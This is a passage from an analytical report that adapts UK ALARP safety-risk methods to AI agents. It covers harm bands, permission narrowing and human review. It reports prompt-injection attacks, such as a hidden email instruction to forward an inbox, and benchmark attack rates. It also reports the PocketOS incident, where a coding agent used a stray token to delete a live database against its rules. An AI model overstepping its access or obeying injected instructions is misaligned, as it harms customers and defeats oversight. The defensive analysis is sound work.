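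Strict limits also take a lot of testing to verify. If the low-income customer makes two £500 claims a year, the agent must wrongly refuse fewer than about 1 in 2,000 such claims to stay below the ceiling for serious losses. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 independent test claims with no wrong refusals.

Bands for individuals also miss small losses spread over many people. A £15 loss from a wrong refusal is below the lowest level for anyone who takes home more than £1,500 a month, even if the agent makes the same mistake with 20,000 customers. CDOIF measures interruptions to drinking water in person-hours, which combine the number of people affected with the length of the interruption. A company would similarly need a second limit on the total that customers could lose from one fault.

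### Can compensation replace a ceiling?

A company can repay a financial loss, unlike a death. On one view, financial loss therefore needs no intolerable band, because a company that repays its customers in full has done them no lasting harm and can decide everything else by weighing costs and benefits.

For small losses repaid quickly, the objection is largely right. Prompt repayment shifts the loss from the customer to the company, which may treat it as an ordinary expense. But repayment often depends on the customer noticing the error and complaining. In CDOIF's treatment of clean-up, an assessor sets the level of harm by how long nature would take to recover unaided, and only then credits clean-up as a safeguard. Compensation could be counted the same way.

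In the £500 example, suppose the company audits refusals and, within a week, finds and repays 90% of the customers it wrongly refused. The low-income customer's chance of a lasting loss falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000 a year, which moves it from the intolerable band into the tolerable one. The company would need evidence for the 90% figure, just as it would for any other safeguard. It should also check that a week is soon enough, since a customer who misses the rent may owe charges that the refund does not cover.

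A promise to compensate customers does not make the risk of financial ruin tolerable. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly freezes a customer's account for three months, and the customer is evicted. The bank can release the balance with interest, but it cannot give back the home. The FCA calls this kind of harm intolerable. Unless the bank has other controls that keep the risk below the tolerable ceiling, the agent should not have the power to freeze accounts.

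## Can privacy harm and damage to reputation be banded too?

A company can usually repay money its agent loses, but it cannot undo the disclosure of private information. If the agent sends a customer's medical history to a stranger, the company can ask the stranger to delete the file, but it cannot make them forget what they read. Privacy harm is also hard to measure, because it has no natural unit such as deaths or pounds.

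### What an agent can do to personal data

The simplest failure is disclosure to the wrong person, such as attaching one customer's statement to another customer's email. An agent can also combine details that reveal little on their own. For example, a shop's agent might infer from a customer's orders that they have diabetes and mention it in a message to a shared family address. An agent can also send data to an outside tool, such as a translation service, where the company no longer controls it, or keep data in its memory and use it months later for a purpose the customer didn't expect.

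The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published an early study of AI agents on 8 January 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The study shows which risks concern the regulator, though the law blog Inside Privacy points out that it is not guidance. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that an agent might infer special category data (the legal term for sensitive information such as a person's health, religion or political opinions) even when its task does not call for it.

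The ICO also warns that an agent may invent a plausible detail about someone and pass it to databases or other agents, which then store or use it as fact. If the detail stays in the agent's memory, it can distort many later decisions about that person.

### Why a count of records is a poor scale

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025) shows that the number of records exposed is an incomplete measure of a privacy breach. In August 2019 the administrator of the Sussex Police pension scheme posted more than 750 benefit statements to old addresses, because its computer system had picked up the wrong address for each officer. Each statement included the officer's date of birth, national insurance number, salary and pension.

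Counting these as 750 equal losses would hide large differences between the officers' situations. One officer's old address belonged to the parents of his ex-partner, with whom he had quarrelled over money, and he feared what the ex-partner might do with details of his income. Another believed that people who wanted him dead could use the information to find him. Others reported only irritation, and 34 indicated that they had not suffered distress.

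When a company assesses an agent's privacy risk, its hypothetical persons should include someone who would be in danger if the wrong person learned where they lived, even if very few customers are in that position.

The harm also depends on who receives the data and whether the company can get it back. The Court of Appeal discussed two cases from the EU's Court of Justice that show the range. In one, a German electronics shop mistakenly gave a customer's papers, including his income and bank details, to another customer. The shop got them back within half an hour, before the other customer had noticed. In the other, the attack on Bulgaria's tax agency, hackers published six million people's data online.

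To work out the total harm, the company must first estimate how badly a disclosure would affect each kind of person, then multiply by the number of people of that kind.

### What is a disclosure worth?

A company must put a price on privacy harm to compare it with the cost of a safeguard. The GDPR's preamble lists harms that a breach can cause, including identity theft, discrimination, financial loss, damage to reputation and loss of professional confidentiality. An assessor can use the list to check for overlooked harms, but it does not rank the harms or put a value on them.

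Courts put figures on privacy harm when they award compensation. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for "non-material damage", which includes distress. In Driver v Crown Prosecution Service (2022), a judge found that the claimant had suffered "a very modest degree of distress" and awarded £250. The Sussex officers' solicitors first asked for £2,000 each for misuse of private information, plus between £1,064.80 and £2,606.30 for the data protection breach. They later reduced this to £1,250 for both claims.

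The Court of Appeal followed the Court of Justice in holding that a claim need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. But it held that fear of misuse counts as damage only if it is well founded, judged by what the person knew or should have known at the time. It thought that strangers would rarely open such a letter, and that the few who did would rarely misuse it. It set no figure and sent the claims back for a court to examine one by one, so some officers may receive nothing.

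Damages are also an imperfect guide because they go only to people who sue and can prove harm. HSE's value for preventing a death is a value for reducing a risk before anyone knows who will suffer, and HSE stresses that it is not the compensation a court would award for a real person's death. An ALARP calculation should likewise count every misdirected letter, including those thrown away unopened, and multiply by the chance that a letter does harm.

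Fines are a worse guide to privacy harm. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum depends on the size of the company. When it sets a fine, the ICO considers the harm to people but also matters such as intent and past breaches, so dividing a fine by the number of victims does not give the harm to each person. In the Sussex case, the ICO took no further action, so a company that used fines to value privacy harm would have valued all 750 disclosures at zero.

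A third approach is to find out what people think their privacy is worth. HSE does something similar for injuries, which it values by comparing how society rates the risk of an injury with the risk of death. A company could survey its customers, but people usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to obtain it, so the answer would depend on which of the two the survey asked about. Asking what customers would accept to give up their privacy seems fairer, since they already have a right to it, and would probably produce the higher figure.

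People's actions can also suggest how worried they are. The pension administrator offered the affected officers free fraud protection, and only 37 of them, about 5%, accepted. This may mean that most officers were not worried. But an officer who feared that criminals would find his family had little reason to want fraud protection, and others may have ignored the letter.

These values differ enough to reverse the result of an ALARP test. Suppose a company's agent emails account statements, and checking the recipient's address would prevent 80 wrong disclosures a year at a cost of £80,000. The lowest value in the table assumes that 5% of disclosures cause £250 of harm and the rest cause none.

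| Value of one disclosure | Basis | Harm prevented per year | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12.50 | £250 of harm in 5% of cases | £1,000 | 80 |
| £250 | Award in Driver | £20,000 | 4 |
| £1,250 | Sussex officers' reduced claim | £100,000 | 0.8 |
| £4,606 | Sussex officers' highest original claim | £368,480 | 0.2 |

With a disproportion factor of 3, the company could refuse the check at the two lower values but not at the two higher ones. The highest value is more than 350 times the lowest, and HSE doubts a narrow refusal even when the inputs are uncertain by only a factor of 3. The claims are what solicitors asked for, not what a court awarded, so the top value is probably too high for an ordinary statement, though it may be far too low for the officer who feared for his life.

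The company can still use the calculation at the extremes. At a factor of 3, it must adopt the check if the check costs £3,000 or less, because even the lowest value justifies spending that much. It can safely refuse only if the check costs more than about £1.1 million. Between those figures the calculation does not give an answer, and the company has to explain its decision in words, as ONR already expects of nuclear operators.

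### Can a company trade privacy against cost at all?

Some people would object to banding privacy harm at all, because the GDPR protects personal data as a fundamental right and they think people should not lose a right whenever protecting it becomes too expensive. Otherwise, a clinic could leave its patients' HIV results exposed on the grounds that a safeguard costs 11 times the damages the patients would receive, even though they were not consulted and gain nothing from the saving.

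HSE's equity-based ceiling already addresses part of this objection, because no saving can justify a risk above it. HSE also recognises that society finds some risks unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme.

Some duties in data protection law also limit the trade, because they make no allowance for cost. Article 32 of the GDPR lets a company weigh cost when it chooses security measures, but a separate rule, data minimisation, limits the company to the data it needs for its purpose. The ICO applies this rule to agents and says an organisation should not give an agent information just because it might be useful later. So a company cannot defend unnecessary access by showing that the expected harm is small.

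The objection still applies below the ceiling, where the company may weigh the remaining risk against cost. But anyone who believes that privacy may never be traded against other things would also have to reject ordinary email, which sometimes reaches the wrong person. A more practical worry is how the company sets the ceiling. If it allows each patient a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of having an HIV result exposed, it accepts about ten exposures a year among 100,000 patients.

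### A ceiling without a frequency

The company could instead base the intolerable band on the type of data and whether it can get the data back. HSE sometimes considers only the consequences when they are particularly serious or their likelihood is very uncertain, and both can be true for an agent that handles sensitive data. CDOIF's environmental scheme also grades harm by recovery, but it keeps frequency limits.

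The bands below are illustrative, and no regulator has endorsed them. An agent's band depends on the worst disclosure it could make if nothing but its own judgement could stop it.

| Data the agent could disclose | To someone bound to return or delete it | To a stranger or the public |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, order history | Broadly acceptable | Tolerable |
| Bank details, national insurance number, salary | Tolerable | Tolerable |
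| Health, religion, sexuality or political opinions; the address of someone in hiding | Tolerable | Intolerable |

A clean test record does not move an agent out of the intolerable band. If a clinic's agent can read patients' test results and email anyone, it stays in that band even after 3,000 tests without a failure. The clinic has to remove one of those abilities, for example by letting the agent send results only to the address on the patient's record. The remaining risk then falls in the tolerable band, and the clinic must reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

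That restriction can fail too. The Sussex letters went to addresses taken from the administrator's own database, so restricting them to the address on file would not have helped. The scheme partly moves the question of frequency to the barrier, because below the ceiling the clinic must still estimate how often its records are wrong. But the clinic can check its address records directly, and it cannot inspect an agent's judgement in the same way.

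The address of someone in hiding is the hardest entry to band. A home address is an ordinary detail for most customers, and the company rarely knows which of them are in danger. It could let customers mark their address as confidential and block the agent from marked records. Some people at risk would not use the option, which is a reason to protect every address more carefully than the usual harm from disclosure would justify.

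The law already makes companies rank privacy risks to some extent. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written study of the risks to people, before any use of personal data that is likely to put them at high risk. The assessor considers both likelihood and severity, but the GDPR does not attach a number to "high". If a high risk remains that the company cannot reduce, it must consult the ICO before it starts. This resembles HSE's upper boundary, although a company that has to consult the regulator does not necessarily have to stop.

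The ICO's work on agents also supports ranking by access and control. It says poorly implemented agents would increase the risk of harm, such as those that have no clear purpose, are linked to databases they do not need, or have owners with no way to secure access, monitor or stop them, or control further sharing. None of these examples depends on the number of records. The ICO does not say which of them should rule an agent out, so the company still has to draw the line between tolerable and intolerable risk. The ICO says organisations retain control over whether to deploy an agent and "the level of risk they tolerate in doing so".

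### Whose reputation?

An agent's mistake can damage the company's reputation, the reputation of a person the agent makes a false statement about, and public trust in agents or their regulators. Companies often record all three as "reputational risk", but the ALARP test treats them differently.

| What suffers | Who bears the harm | Place in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The company's standing, share price or customer base | The company | Optional; a saving that reduces the cost |
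| The good name of a person the agent misdescribes | That person | A benefit of prevention, multiplied by the disproportion factor |
| Public trust | Society | Mainly for regulators, who may set rules for companies to follow |

A company that chooses to count its own reputation should subtract the avoided loss from the cost of a measure, as it would with avoided repairs, without multiplying it. Otherwise it could favour measures that protect its image over measures that protect people. Suppose it can afford only one of two controls. One stops its agent from admitting mistakes to customers, which would avoid £40,000 in lost sales. The other prevents mistakes that cost customers £20,000. If the company counted the sales as a benefit, hiding mistakes would look twice as valuable as preventing them.

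When an agent misdescribes a person, the harm falls on someone outside the company, so preventing it belongs on the benefit side of the ALARP test. For example, a shop's agent might wrongly decide that a customer has made fraudulent refund claims and report this to other retailers. The customer may lose accounts, credit or even a job, and none of this appears in the shop's own losses.

The false report is also inaccurate personal data, so the customer may have claims in both defamation and data protection. In England and Wales, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the person's reputation. The Court of Appeal has confirmed that data protection law has no such threshold. A customer might therefore lose a defamation claim over a false fraud warning that reached a single retailer, but still receive compensation under the GDPR.

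A company can band this harm by asking how badly the false statement could hurt the person and whether the company could correct it. If the agent logs every recipient, the shop can send a correction the next day, and most of the harm may be temporary. If the warning has passed through other companies' agents, as in the ICO's example of spreading errors, the shop may not know who needs the correction. If a false accusation could lead to someone losing their home, the limits for ruinous financial loss should apply, because the financial bands already class that loss as ruinous.

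### Public trust

HSE covers the loss of public trust under societal concerns. It describes the harm as a loss of confidence in the arrangements for protecting people, and so in the regulator and the duty holders. It says this loss of confidence can extend to hazards other than the one that caused it.

Societal concerns can justify controls that risk figures alone would not. Four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993. HSE notes that adventure activities had caused few deaths, and that the state normally reserves licensing for activities such as making explosives or running nuclear plants. Public consultation still supported licensing commercial providers of some adventure activities, and the regulations took effect in 1996.

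AI agents share several features that HSE associates with societal concerns. People find it hard to judge the danger, the company receives the savings while customers bear the consequences of many errors, and those affected may include children or other vulnerable people. The ICO makes a similar connection. The announcement of its study (ICO, 2026) quotes William Malcolm, an ICO executive director, as saying that people need assurance that their personal information is secure before they trust agents.

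A company cannot easily put a price on this loss, because much of it falls on others. If one bank's agent leaks its customers' records, customers of other banks may stop trusting their own banks' agents, and the regulator may lose credibility. Under HSE's approach, duty holders must always give weight to the possibility of many deaths in one accident, but they consider other societal concerns only where regulations, approved codes or HSE guidance say so. By the same reasoning, the ICO or Parliament would decide whether public trust requires stricter controls on agents, for example on those that handle children's records.

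Regulators also have to judge whether a public reaction will last. HSE notes that media coverage and disputes between experts can turn a small risk into a large public concern, and that rules made in response to a passing concern carry "heavy penalties". A widely shared story about an agent's rude reply is probably weaker grounds for a new rule than a little-publicised series of disclosures of personal information to violent ex-partners.

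It is less clear whether a company should use a higher disproportion factor for a leak that affects many people at once, as HSE suggests for accidents that kill many. A mass leak may be worse than the same number of separate disclosures, because criminals can search or sell a large collection of records. But each person affected may be less likely to become a target. The company can account for both effects in its estimate of harm per person, and should raise the factor only if it has another reason to think a mass leak is worse.

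## When are narrower permissions reasonably practicable?

A clinic that lets its agent email test results only to the address on the patient's record no longer relies on the agent to choose the right recipient. Under safety law, this kind of control ranks above instructions and supervision. ONR's order of preference follows the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999. A duty holder should eliminate a hazard where it can, for example by switching to a hydraulic fluid that does not burn. If it can't, it should reduce the hazard, for example by keeping less of a chemical on site. It should rely on controlling the hazard only after that, and should prefer engineered protection to administrative controls such as written procedures.

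A company can apply the same order to its refund agent.

| Safety law | For an agent | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Use no agent, or a fixed workflow | A program pays for any parcel the warehouse has scanned as returned |
| Reduce the hazard | Give the agent less access | The agent sees one customer's orders and can refund up to £100 |
| Control it by engineering | Make actions reversible | Payments wait a day, and staff can cancel them |
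| Control it by procedure | Supervise the agent | A clerk approves refunds |

A fixed workflow is an ordinary program that follows the same steps every time. It may use a language model for one small job, such as sorting complaints by topic, but the model never determines which step comes next.

Under HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, a duty holder using such a ranking in design starts with the safest practicable option and moves to the next safest only after showing that the first is not reasonably practicable. For refunds, the safest option may be to have no agent at all. A company can often reject that because it would lose the savings that justified the project, but it should also consider partial options, as ONR expects of nuclear operators. Suppose 140,000 of the company's 200,000 claims a year concern parcels already scanned as returned.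 A program can pay those and leave the agent 60,000. The agent's error rate might rise because the remaining claims are harder, but it would have far fewer chances to make a mistake.

Instructions in an agent's prompt are a procedure that the agent may not follow. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attacks on each of four models in each of two modes. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average when the agent chose its actions step by step, and 79.05% when it planned first. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, because they were better at following complex instructions, including the attacker's. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents commonly picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after the weaker tool had briefly failed. Prompts telling them not to helped only a little after such failures.

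### Ways to narrow an agent's access

The simplest limit is read-only access, which lets an agent look things up but not change them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends it as the default but notes that it does not prevent disclosure, since anything the agent can read may appear in its output. Cutting read access too far is also dangerous, and the same work cites a company's account of agents that made decisions from partial information.

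A company can also restrict the agent to the record of the customer it is serving. The software between the agent and the database adds that customer's number, a value the agent cannot change, to every query. Without such a limit, an agent that logs in with the company's own credentials can give people information they have no right to see. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem inside companies, where an employee without access to a code repository could ask the agent to fetch its contents. For personal data that the task does not need, data minimisation requires the limit whatever it costs.

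Spending caps limit the loss even if the agent's judgement fails completely. The company needs a cap per customer and a daily total as well as a cap on each refund, because an agent could otherwise split a £1,000 refund into ten refunds of £100.

An allow-list names the tools an agent may use, and the software blocks everything else. A finer allow-list can also limit what the agent may do with each tool. In an example from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), an agent must summarise a user's recent emails and send the user the summary on Slack. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The allow-list permits Slack messages only to the user and does not permit sending email, so the software refuses to forward the inbox, whatever the model decides.

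Making an agent's permissions expire is one way to narrow them. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that issues a separate permit for each action. In its banking example, a permit to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. To get one, the agent must already hold a permit to check the balance, and the gate rejects a recipient whose name appears only in untrusted text, such as a note attached to an old transaction. Repeated refusals lower the agent's trust score. By default, the agent loses the power to change anything after two anomalies and all its permits after three.

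Few tools come with such short-lived credentials. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way to give an application limited access without sharing a password.

A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can run code without reaching live systems. It protects those systems only if it contains no credentials for them.

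Permissions can also be narrowed by limiting how they are combined. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive data or systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to plant an instruction, collect private data and send it out. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision.

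A refund agent normally has all three, because it reads messages from strangers, sees customer accounts and pays out money. The company could let it pay refunds only to the original card and reply only to the address on file. Meta offers the rule as a design principle and reports no tests of it. It also warns that the rule is not enough to prevent an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions.

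### The PocketOS deletion

One such mistake happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes a post about the incident by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It found an API token, a string that works as a password for software, and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway, in nine seconds.

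The volume held the live database and its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that reservations disappeared and some rental firms could not find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars. Early reports said the latest usable backup was months old, but Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the provider later recovered all the data.

Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the token was meant for a limited function but carried broad rights over the company's systems at Railway. Railway already offered narrower project tokens, which its *Public API Reference* describes as working only in one environment of one project. If the agent had had access only to a project token for the test environment, Railway's system would have refused to delete the live volume. A project token for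 the live environment would probably not have helped, since it covers that whole environment. The company therefore also needed to keep every live credential away from the machine where the agent worked.

Creating a project token takes minutes, but using one can be inconvenient. In the forum thread *Generating tokens for PR deployments*, a Railway employee told a customer that project tokens do not suit work with temporary environments and recommended an account-level token instead. The employee said that Railway offered nothing more granular. A company that needs an account-level token for this work could run those jobs on a separate machine that its agents cannot reach.

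Suppose the separation costs £2,000 a year in staff time, and a deletion would cost the company's customers £50,000. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company must pay for the separation if it would prevent at least one deletion every 75 years. Few companies could show that their agents would cause deletions less often than that.

Railway also made volume deletions through its API reversible. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but API deletions took effect at once. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced the same 48-hour period for the API. This protects every customer, including those who have left a powerful token on a developer's machine. In its guidance, ONR prefers collective measures like this to those that protect people one at a time.

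PocketOS had given the agent safety rules, and when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the ones it had broken. That explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can give plausible reasons that don't match the actual cause, but the rules clearly failed either way. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", as quoted in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*.

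### What narrowing costs

The sacrifice includes engineering time, upkeep and the work the agent can no longer do, which HSE's rules count as lost productivity. The checks add almost no delay, taking less than 0.2 milliseconds each in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system.

Writing the rules takes longer. For every tool in their tests, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had to specify what it acts on, which purposes justify its use and, where relevant, which of its inputs need protection. Systems that track where each piece of data came from, such as CaMeL and Fides, also need someone to label the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) marked a field as untrusted if any attack in its benchmark used it, but a company has no list of future attacks.

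Mistakes in the rules can let attacks through or block legitimate work. Some of the attacks that got past Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's gate used fields that nobody had labelled. In their customer-service rules, an automatic checker found a conflict that prevented the agent from ever deleting a customer's record. A company would have to repeat this checking whenever it added a tool.

To measure lost work, researchers have to run ordinary tasks as well as attacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also calls for measuring wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria. Many researchers use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. Its attacks hide malicious instructions in the data an agent reads.

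Shi and colleagues tested their allow-lists on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A language model wrote a list for each task and proposed changes to it as the work went on. A separate program, which used no language model, checked each change, and any that would widen the agent's permissions needed approval. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without the lists and 1.0% with them, even though the researchers approved every widening automatically to imitate a careless user. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with the lists as without them. A cruder method, which chose a set of tools before the task began and ignored how the agent used them, stopped fewer attacks and left more ordinary tasks unfinished.

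Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested their gate on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark of similar attacks, with these results.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without the gate | With the gate | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
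| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

The losses were measured on few tasks. A 7.2-point loss on AgentDojo is seven of its 97 tasks, and the InjecAgent figures come from 51 tasks. The researchers ran each condition once, so part of each difference may be chance. The attack success rates of zero are also uncertain. No attack succeeded in 949 attempts on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4, which would put the true rate below about 0.3% if the attempts were independent, but they reuse the same 97 tasks. The attempts also don't include an attacker who has studied the gate.

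The two teams disagree about how much allow-lists reduce task completion. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Shi and colleagues' system and found that the agent completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78.35% under their own gate and about 81% with no protection. They attribute the loss to lists that allowed only the values the model had anticipated. They were testing a competitor, and their own system had an advantage because they wrote its rules by hand after reading descriptions of the tasks, whereas a company does not know in advance what customers will ask for.

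The design of the limits can matter more than their strictness. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an agent using its access-control system completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while task success fell by up to 34% under a rival system, IsolateGPT. This comparison, too, comes from a system's own designers.

An agent that is denied access to information may invent an answer instead of leaving the task unfinished. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) warns that an overly restrictive defence can lead to these "hallucinated fallbacks". A company should therefore test both whether the block works and what the agent then tells customers.

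### From attack rates to the cost test

The ALARP test depends on both how often attacks succeed and how often they are attempted, and these experiments measure only the first. Suppose the refund agent handles 200,000 tasks a year and a gate prevents it from completing 7.2% of them. Clerks then handle those 14,400 tasks at £3 each, for a total of £43,200. If one task in 2,000 contains an attack, the agent receives 100 attacks a year. Suppose 33 would succeed without the gate and none with it, and that each success costs a customer £500. The gate then prevents £16,500 of harm at 2.6 times that cost. This is below a disproportion factor of 3, so the company must install the gate.

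If only one message in 5,000 contained an attack, about 13 attacks would succeed without the gate and the ratio would be 6.6. The company could reject the gate, but it would still have to consider cheaper limits. Paying refunds only to the original card would stop an attacker from diverting them. If 1% of customers had changed cards and needed a clerk, this limit would cost £6,000 a year. It would prevent £6,500 of harm if every attack aimed to divert a refund, so the company would have to adopt it.

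The company can also use different limits for different actions. It might apply the full gate only to refunds above £200 and let the agent answer questions about delivery dates with read-only access.

### Do narrow permissions defeat the purpose of an agent?

Companies buy agents to handle requests that nobody planned for, and every limit removes some of that flexibility. An agent that can do only what its owner foresaw may cost more than a fixed workflow and work little better.

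HSE allows for a version of this objection. If a business could not achieve its "very essence or ethos" without a particular design, HSE could not block the business by rejecting that design. The duty holder would still have to reduce the design's risks to ALARP. HSE says such cases "will be rare", because most businesses can achieve their essential purpose in several ways.

A shoe shop could not rely on this exception for its refund agent, because its business is selling shoes and it can pay refunds through clerks, a program or a restricted agent. A firm that investigates cyberattacks for its clients has a stronger case, since its agent may need to read unfamiliar systems and run commands that nobody can list in advance. But that would justify only the access the investigation needs. The firm could still have the agent work on a copy of the client's data, give it credentials that expire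 when the investigation ends, and prevent it from deleting anything.

Other companies have to estimate the flexibility they would lose with narrower permissions, as they would any other cost. They could run the agent with narrow permissions on a sample of past cases and count the tasks it fails to finish. A claim that the agent "needs" full access does not show that the loss is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

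Permissions can also change during a task. Meta describes an agent that starts by browsing the web with no access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate externally when it moves on to internal systems. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of changes to the allow-lists widened the agent's permissions and needed approval. When a person reviewed the initial lists and each widening, no attacks succeeded.

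## When is human review reasonably practicable?

Narrow permissions still leave errors that a person might catch. If a phone company lets its agent cancel contracts, the agent will sometimes cancel the wrong one, and the company could have an employee check each cancellation beforehand. ONR's order of preference puts this kind of check last. A company should therefore settle the agent's permissions first, then ask whether review is worth its cost for the remaining errors.

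### Four kinds of review

A person can approve every action before the agent takes it, or only selected actions, such as those that move money or can't be undone. The company can instead check a sample of finished actions, or give someone the power to stop the agent while it works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers who use coding agents also set limits in advance and plan the work with the agent.

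Reviewing a sample of completed actions can't prevent the errors it finds, so it suits actions that the company can reverse. It is most useful for detecting faults that repeat. If a fault affects 1 in 100 actions, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If reviewers notice only half of the faults in the sample, they would need to review about 600 actions for the same chance of catching one.

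Being able to stop an agent helps only if harm builds up slowly enough for someone to react. It would not have saved the PocketOS volume, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

### The break-even rule

Under the gross-disproportion test, a company must adopt review if

cost per review < disproportion factor × error rate × share caught × harm per error

The cost per review is mostly the reviewer's time, plus the cost of redoing correct actions that the reviewer refuses. The disproportion factor is the ratio of cost to benefit above which the company may refuse a measure. The error rate is the share of reviewed actions that are wrong once the agent's other controls are in place. The share caught is the proportion of those wrong actions that reviewers stop. The harm per error is the average loss to customers and other outsiders when a wrong action goes through.

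Suppose the phone company's agent handles 100,000 requests a year. In 2,000 of them it cancels a line or moves a number to a new SIM card, which a fraudster could use to receive the customer's security codes. A human check of one request takes five minutes and costs £2, and reviewers catch half the errors.

| Requests reviewed | Number | Errors | Harm per error | Cost of review | Harm prevented | Cost ÷ benefit |
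|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations and SIM changes | 2,000 | 80 | £400 | £4,000 | £16,000 | 0.25 |
| All other requests | 98,000 | 420 | £10 | £196,000 | £2,100 | 93 |
| Everything | 100,000 | 500 | £72 | £200,000 | £18,100 | 11 |

With a disproportion factor of 3, the rule justifies spending up to £24 per check if staff review only cancellations and SIM changes, but only 54p if they review everything. Reviewing everything usually fails the test because each check costs about the same, while most actions are correct and most errors cost little. In this example, cancellations and SIM changes account for 2% of the checks and 88% of the benefit.

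Whether human review is reasonably practicable depends on how well the company picks out the risky actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 100,000 tasks a year at £2 a check, that difference would cost £19,200 a year.

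### How many errors do reviewers catch?

People tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this problem to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

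Four recent studies measured how many of an agent's errors people catch. The largest is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, a coding agent that asks permission before running commands, and replaced one of its requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check.

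Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and refused about 6% of the actions the user needed.

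Programmers did worse when the errors were harder to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did short Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had run extra checks, but often these could not have exposed the defect.

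Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge whether answers that an agent had found on the web were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the usual display of the agent's steps. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%).

The share of errors that reviewers catch strongly affects the break-even point. The last column is based on a cost of £2 per check, a 1% error rate and a disproportion factor of 3.

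| Who reviewed what | Errors caught | Review passes if harm per error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Testers approving coding commands | 13.6% | £490 |
| Programmers checking code | 39% | £170 |
| Technology staff checking web answers | 54% | £120 |
| Members of the public approving everyday actions | 59.6% | £110 |

These rates do not apply directly to an office agent. The three higher rates may be too optimistic, because at least a third of those reviewers' tasks contained an error. Errors are much rarer in most real work, so reviewers have more reason to stop looking for them.

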